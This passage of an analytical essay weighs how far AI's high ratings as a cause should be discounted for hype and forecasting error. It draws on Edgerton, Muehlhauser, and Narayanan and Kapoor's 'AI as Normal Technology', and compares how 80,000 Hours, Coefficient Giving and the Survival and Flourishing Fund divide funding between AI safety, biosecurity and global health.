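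The correlation may differ between fields, and forecasts about computing have come true more often than most. If r is 0.8 for a computing technology rated 1.5 and 0.4 for a medical one rated 2.5, multiplying each rating by its r gives expected true positions of 1.2 and 1.0. The computing technology should therefore come first, despite its lower rating.

Allowing for error in the rankings shrinks the largest claimed differences most. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours scored work on AI risk in 2016 as over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries. The scores are logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten. If they had a correlation of 0.5 with the true values and the same spread, the best guess on that scale would halve the gap in points, leaving AI risk about 32 times more promising.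 That would still favour AI, but if returns to spending were logarithmic, a 32-fold rise in spending on AI risk would be enough to close the gap, rather than a thousandfold rise.

### Does AI belong with the over-promised technologies?

A funder also has to decide whether to discount AI's high rating more or less than the average technology's. The historian David Edgerton gave evidence on this to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in December 2017. He read out a speech that Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, had given in 1963 about computers overtaking human memory and judgment, and machines that might take control (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). Edgerton also recalled that the American historian Harry Elmer Barnes had announced a "fourth industrial revolution" in 1948, based on atomic energy and supersonic transport. He said people should assume, unless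 there was evidence to the contrary, that most such talk was "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

Edgerton expected any single technique to have a small effect on the whole economy, and thought Brexit would probably affect children's job prospects much more than AI would. He also warned that hype does harm. In his view, Britain would have been better off without Concorde or its advanced gas-cooled nuclear reactors.

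He was probably right about the first few years. AI's effect was hard to find even in American productivity figures before 2026, while most economists who have studied Brexit think it has noticeably reduced British output. But the children he had in mind have barely started work, so it is too early to judge the longer term. He also said people had made the same mistake about information technology as about space rockets, yet economists count information technology among the few general-purpose technologies. Wilson was wrong that machine tools could already reproduce themselves unaided, but right that computers would be good at costings and wage sheets.

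Edgerton allowed for evidence to the contrary, and the dispute is largely about how strong that evidence now is. Suppose one in ten technologies hailed as revolutionary turns out to be so, which makes the starting odds for AI 1 to 9. If evidence like AI's present abilities and use appears thirty times as often for real revolutions as for false ones, the odds become 30 to 9, a probability of 77%. If it appears only three times as often, the probability is 25%, so two people who agree about the historical record can still reach opposite conclusions about AI.

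The evidence has changed greatly since 2017. At the same hearing, the statistician David Spiegelhalter called the field "full of puff for decade after decade". He thought recent advances such as automatic translation were extraordinary, but said that whether any of them counted as intelligent was another matter. At the time, the most famous AI program played Go. Current systems write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, and about half of American adults use them, far more people than ever flew on Concorde. These changes make the higher figure much more plausible than the lower one, at least on whether AI will matter a great deal.

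### How bad was the old AI hype?

Muehlhauser examined the view that AI's history of hype should make people doubt today's forecasts, and found that some of the best-known examples are poorly supported. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months, though it could barely travel down a straight corridor, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

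Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual jobs, in operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services.

Other forecasts were as optimistic as their reputation suggests. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that in 1978 machines would begin designing ever better machines, setting off an explosion of progress. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

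Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and thinks the second wave, in the early 1980s, was about useful expert systems rather than human-level AI. The evidence that researchers keep wrongly predicting human-level AI therefore comes mostly from one period and a small group of people. But expert systems still count as a second disappointment in a ranking by impact, because governments and companies had expected them to have large economic effects. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories, and was working for a funder that was deciding how much to spend on AI risk.

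### AI as another electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Edgerton that people should treat AI like other technologies, but they have different technologies in mind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow to arrive, even if AI's abilities keep advancing fast. Someone who accepted their whole argument could still rank AI first for 2060.

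*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies build them into code editors, and individuals then use those editors to make simple apps, which may eventually lead to software tailored to each person. Each stage has its own delays, and better AI doesn't remove most of them. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known.

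Narayanan and Kapoor also think people confuse having access to AI with using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI's next model had already sharply increased the use of reasoning.

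*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is a fair point, since a slow start is compatible with almost any later path. But it doesn't answer the argument about bottlenecks, because laws and habits would slow a very unusual technology too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to test, which is a more serious difficulty. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it is about AI's impact rather than its ability. But they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and one person quoted in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*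 (2026) calls them superhuman at forecasting. If that holds for elections and against teams of trained people, the prediction was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis could be wrong too, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about the limits of forecasting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about society did not even get the direction right overall, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. Wise also found that forecasts from before 1940 were more accurate about technology than about its social effects. Direct evidence about AI is therefore a good reason to rank it high, but a much weaker guide to which of its effects a government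 should prepare for.

### When one technology changes the risk from another

AI may affect safety quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker can use AI at once, while a company may need years to reorganise its work around it. The effect on safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

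It is misleading to treat AI and engineered pandemics as separate entries competing for the same money, because AI could make such pandemics more likely. The specialists who put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% raised it to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. If better screening of synthetic DNA orders prevented a third of such epidemics, it would cut the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Learning that AI is more dangerous in this way would therefore make the screening five times as valuable, and a funder who moved money from biosecurity to AI because AI ranked higher might be making a mistake.

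AI can also reduce other risks. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these programs became important tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Both writers still expect a difficult transition, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

Funders' categories overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity and cybersecurity in its programme on "AI resilience". Another funder could count the same biosecurity grant under pandemics.

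### The costs of being wrong

Overrating a risk wastes money and can lead to harmful rules, while underrating it can leave people unprotected. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of a £10,000 billion disaster by a tenth. It is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%, so a government would buy the measure whichever figure it used. If the measure cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the government's choice would depend on which group it believed.

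This kind of calculation favours cheap precautions even when experts disagree widely. People can also abuse it by imagining a disaster large enough to justify almost any expense. Discounting extreme ratings, as the model with r does, offers some protection against this.

The choice of policy matters as much as the probability of harm. A research grant that turns out to be unnecessary wastes only money. Restrictions on technology can do far more harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption. The US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would have to keep growing, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the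 best ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means helping society withstand attacks wherever they come from, for example by screening DNA orders or paying people to report software flaws. These measures are useful even if AI turns out to matter less than expected. But resilience is a weaker answer to an AI system that escapes human control. For that risk, they rely on their view that keeping control doesn't seem particularly hard, which many of the experts who give high estimates of AI risk reject. Encryption is also an imperfect precedent because a bad law, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

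### How two organisations choose

80,000 Hours has moved furthest towards AI. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to AI that matches human abilities. Its choice depends on values as well as forecasts, because it judges a problem's size mainly by the effect on future generations. On its published scale, a 1% reduction in extinction risk equals saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and says that people with different values can substitute their own. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could accept all its forecasts and still rank malaria above AI.

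Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety but divides its money more evenly. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about $400 million of that as AI safety, based on public grants from two funds, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Both AI safety figures are rough. In the same year, Coefficient Giving committed another $1 billion to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health charities. That commitment will reach $4.5 billion by the end of 2028.

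The two halves have different justifications. Berger writes that faster progress in AI "heightens the stakes" and wants the organisation to keep betting on neglected and sometimes weird topics. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, justifies funding malaria prevention by the disease's known toll, an estimated 610,000 deaths in 2024, and by the cheap, well-tested ways to prevent it. One grant of $62.6 million will pay for nets to protect over 27 million Nigerians, at about $2.30 per person. No AI safety grant has a comparable figure, because nobody knows how much any of them lowers the risk. Reid acknowledges that extra money makes each further grant less cost-effective, but expects GiveWell to find more good opportunities than it can fund.

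Other funders with similar concerns concentrate their money much more. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biological risks. The estimate comes from sorting 89 recipients into one or two causes each, mostly by looking at their websites.

Dividing the money between causes gives less protection against misjudging AI than it seems to. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main donor, have much of their wealth invested in AI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, there would be less money for AI safety, which one commenter on Chen's questions suggested might be fine because the money would matter less. But there could also be less money for malaria nets, which would be as useful as before.
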